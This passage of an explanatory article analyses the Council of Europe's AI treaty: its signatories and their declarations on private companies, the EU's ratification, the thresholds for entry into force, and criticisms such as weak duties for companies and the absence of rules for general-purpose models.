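Article 3(1)(b), a compromise, requires each party either to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had declared their choice by October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies.

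Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, but did not name any. The rest of its declaration on companies repeats the treaty's requirement that the measures fit the treaty's purpose. The declaration does not specify what Ukrainian companies will have to do, or whether the government plans a law, guidelines or a voluntary code.

The EU promised to apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act, and added that other EU laws might also contribute. This commitment is much firmer than Ukraine's, but it requires little new from companies in the EU. EU governments approved ratification through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which provides that the Union will carry out the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. A French employer that uses AI to sort job applications must therefore follow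 the AI Act with or without the treaty, while a Ukrainian employer with the same software has no specific duties under the treaty until Ukraine decides on its measures.

The EU's promise could matter more if its lawmakers later weaken the AI Act, because once the treaty is in force, the EU would still have an obligation to the other parties to provide some protection against harm from companies. But this safeguard is weak, since the EU could amend its declaration and switch to "other appropriate measures".

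The remaining 18 signatories do not have to choose until they ratify. They include the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable AI models.

### Who has signed

The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. By June 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories.

| Date of signature | Signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Britain, the EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United States | 10 |
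| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | 21 |

The dates come from the Dutch database, and the Council of Europe (2026) also counts Albania as the 21st. The European Commission is probably mistaken in listing Montenegro among those who signed in Vilnius, since Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* names the other ten but not Montenegro.

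France, Germany and Italy have not signed the treaty themselves, so the Council of Europe's statement in publicity from mid-2026 that the signatories include "all G7 members" is true only if the EU's signature counts for them. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

### The EU's ratification and the two thresholds

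The European Parliament approved ratification on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its resolution, Parliament consented to the treaty's "conclusion", the EU's term for becoming a party. The news site European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the vote as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed eighteen months earlier. EU governments gave their approval on 21 April, and the Union ratified on 15 May at a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

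The treaty enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not itself a member state, although all 27 of its countries are. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states. The fourth could come from a non-member such as Japan.

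Those three are unlikely to be EU countries. EU governments decided that "only the Union should become a party", citing the overlap with EU law that had also led the Commission to negotiate on their behalf. That leaves 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, of which 15 have signed. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not, though Serbia promised to in 2024.

EU countries might still join later because of a dispute over votes. The treaty does not set how many votes each party has in the Conference of the Parties, which must agree on its rules by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its countries. If it fails to get them, the Commission is supposed to propose that those countries join alongside the Union. The other parties have good reason to resist, because 27 votes would outnumber the other 20 current signatories combined, but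 if they refuse, the 27 countries may join with their own votes.

### Has it taken effect?

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed one ratification, the EU's, and no date of entry into force. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. That ratification would have had to arrive by the end of August for the treaty to be in force in early December. Ratifications after 23 October could not bring it into force before February 2027.

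Some websites give a different account. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), the AI auditing firm BABL AI reported that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025 and named Britain, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified it. The Dutch database shows that Britain, Norway and Moldova have signed but not ratified the treaty, and that France has not signed it. The Council of Europe, which receives the ratifications, still counted only one ratification in mid-2026.

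Switzerland shows why ratification is slow. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the following month. It is now drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment to implement the treaty. Public consultation on the draft is not due until spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Swiss federal communications office (OFCOM). Parliament would still have to consider the law after that.

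The United States signed under President Joe Biden. One of his senior officials told the Financial Times that the United States saw "significant added value" in the Council of Europe's work on AI, according to Proto Thema's *Financial Times USA UK and EU to sign agreement on AI standards* (2024). In October 2026 the country was still listed as a signatory but had not ratified. President Donald Trump's administration does not appear to have taken a public position on the signature. In February 2025 it refused to sign a separate declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. Gizmodo's headline calls that declaration a treaty, which may have led some readers to think the United States had rejected the AI Convention. Ratification under Trump still looks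 unlikely.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics' main objection is that the treaty requires too little of private companies. During the negotiations, Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) warned that leaving companies out might make the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on". The final text includes them, but a government can meet its obligation with measures as vague as Ukraine's. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, called it "a strong and balanced text", as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reported. The research institute GPPi is more reserved and finds "both ambition and compromise" in the treaty.

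Defenders argue that a flexible treaty can reach countries that would never adopt rules as detailed as the AI Act. The Commission made this argument when it proposed ratification, describing the treaty as a common minimum standard that parties can exceed. The United States, Canada and Japan have no law like the AI Act, so their signatures support the argument, but none of them has ratified the treaty.

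Its reach is also uneven. Schwab and colleagues point out that no country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after it had finished the text. Countries that did not take part cannot join until the treaty is in force, and then only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

When the convention was signed, Computer Weekly reported that commentators saw loopholes in it and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. The standard defense of the national security exemption is that human rights law still applies to exempt activities. This is convincing for Council of Europe members, because people can take them to the European Court of Human Rights, but less so for the United States or Israel, which are outside the court's jurisdiction. The Conference of the Parties may not do much to narrow the exemption,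 because EU governments have told the Commission, which will represent the Union there, not to discuss national security uses of AI.

The treaty also contains no obligations specifically for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models fit its definition of AI, but its risk measures focus on a system's context and intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its developer may be in a different country from the businesses that build products on it.

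National laws seldom fill this gap. Schwab and colleagues studied rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. A government could therefore join the treaty, keep its existing laws on how organisations use AI, and still have no binding rules for the companies that train the models.

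Defenders reply that governments can add to a framework treaty later, and the AI Convention's preamble provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. Alain Berset, the current Secretary General, has argued that AI rules must also cover future technology and protect people "whatever the technology". But every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect, so one government could block new duties on model developers. A separate treaty would avoid that veto but bind only the countries that joined it. The Conference of the Parties, which is supposed to consider such additions, cannot meet until the convention enters into force.
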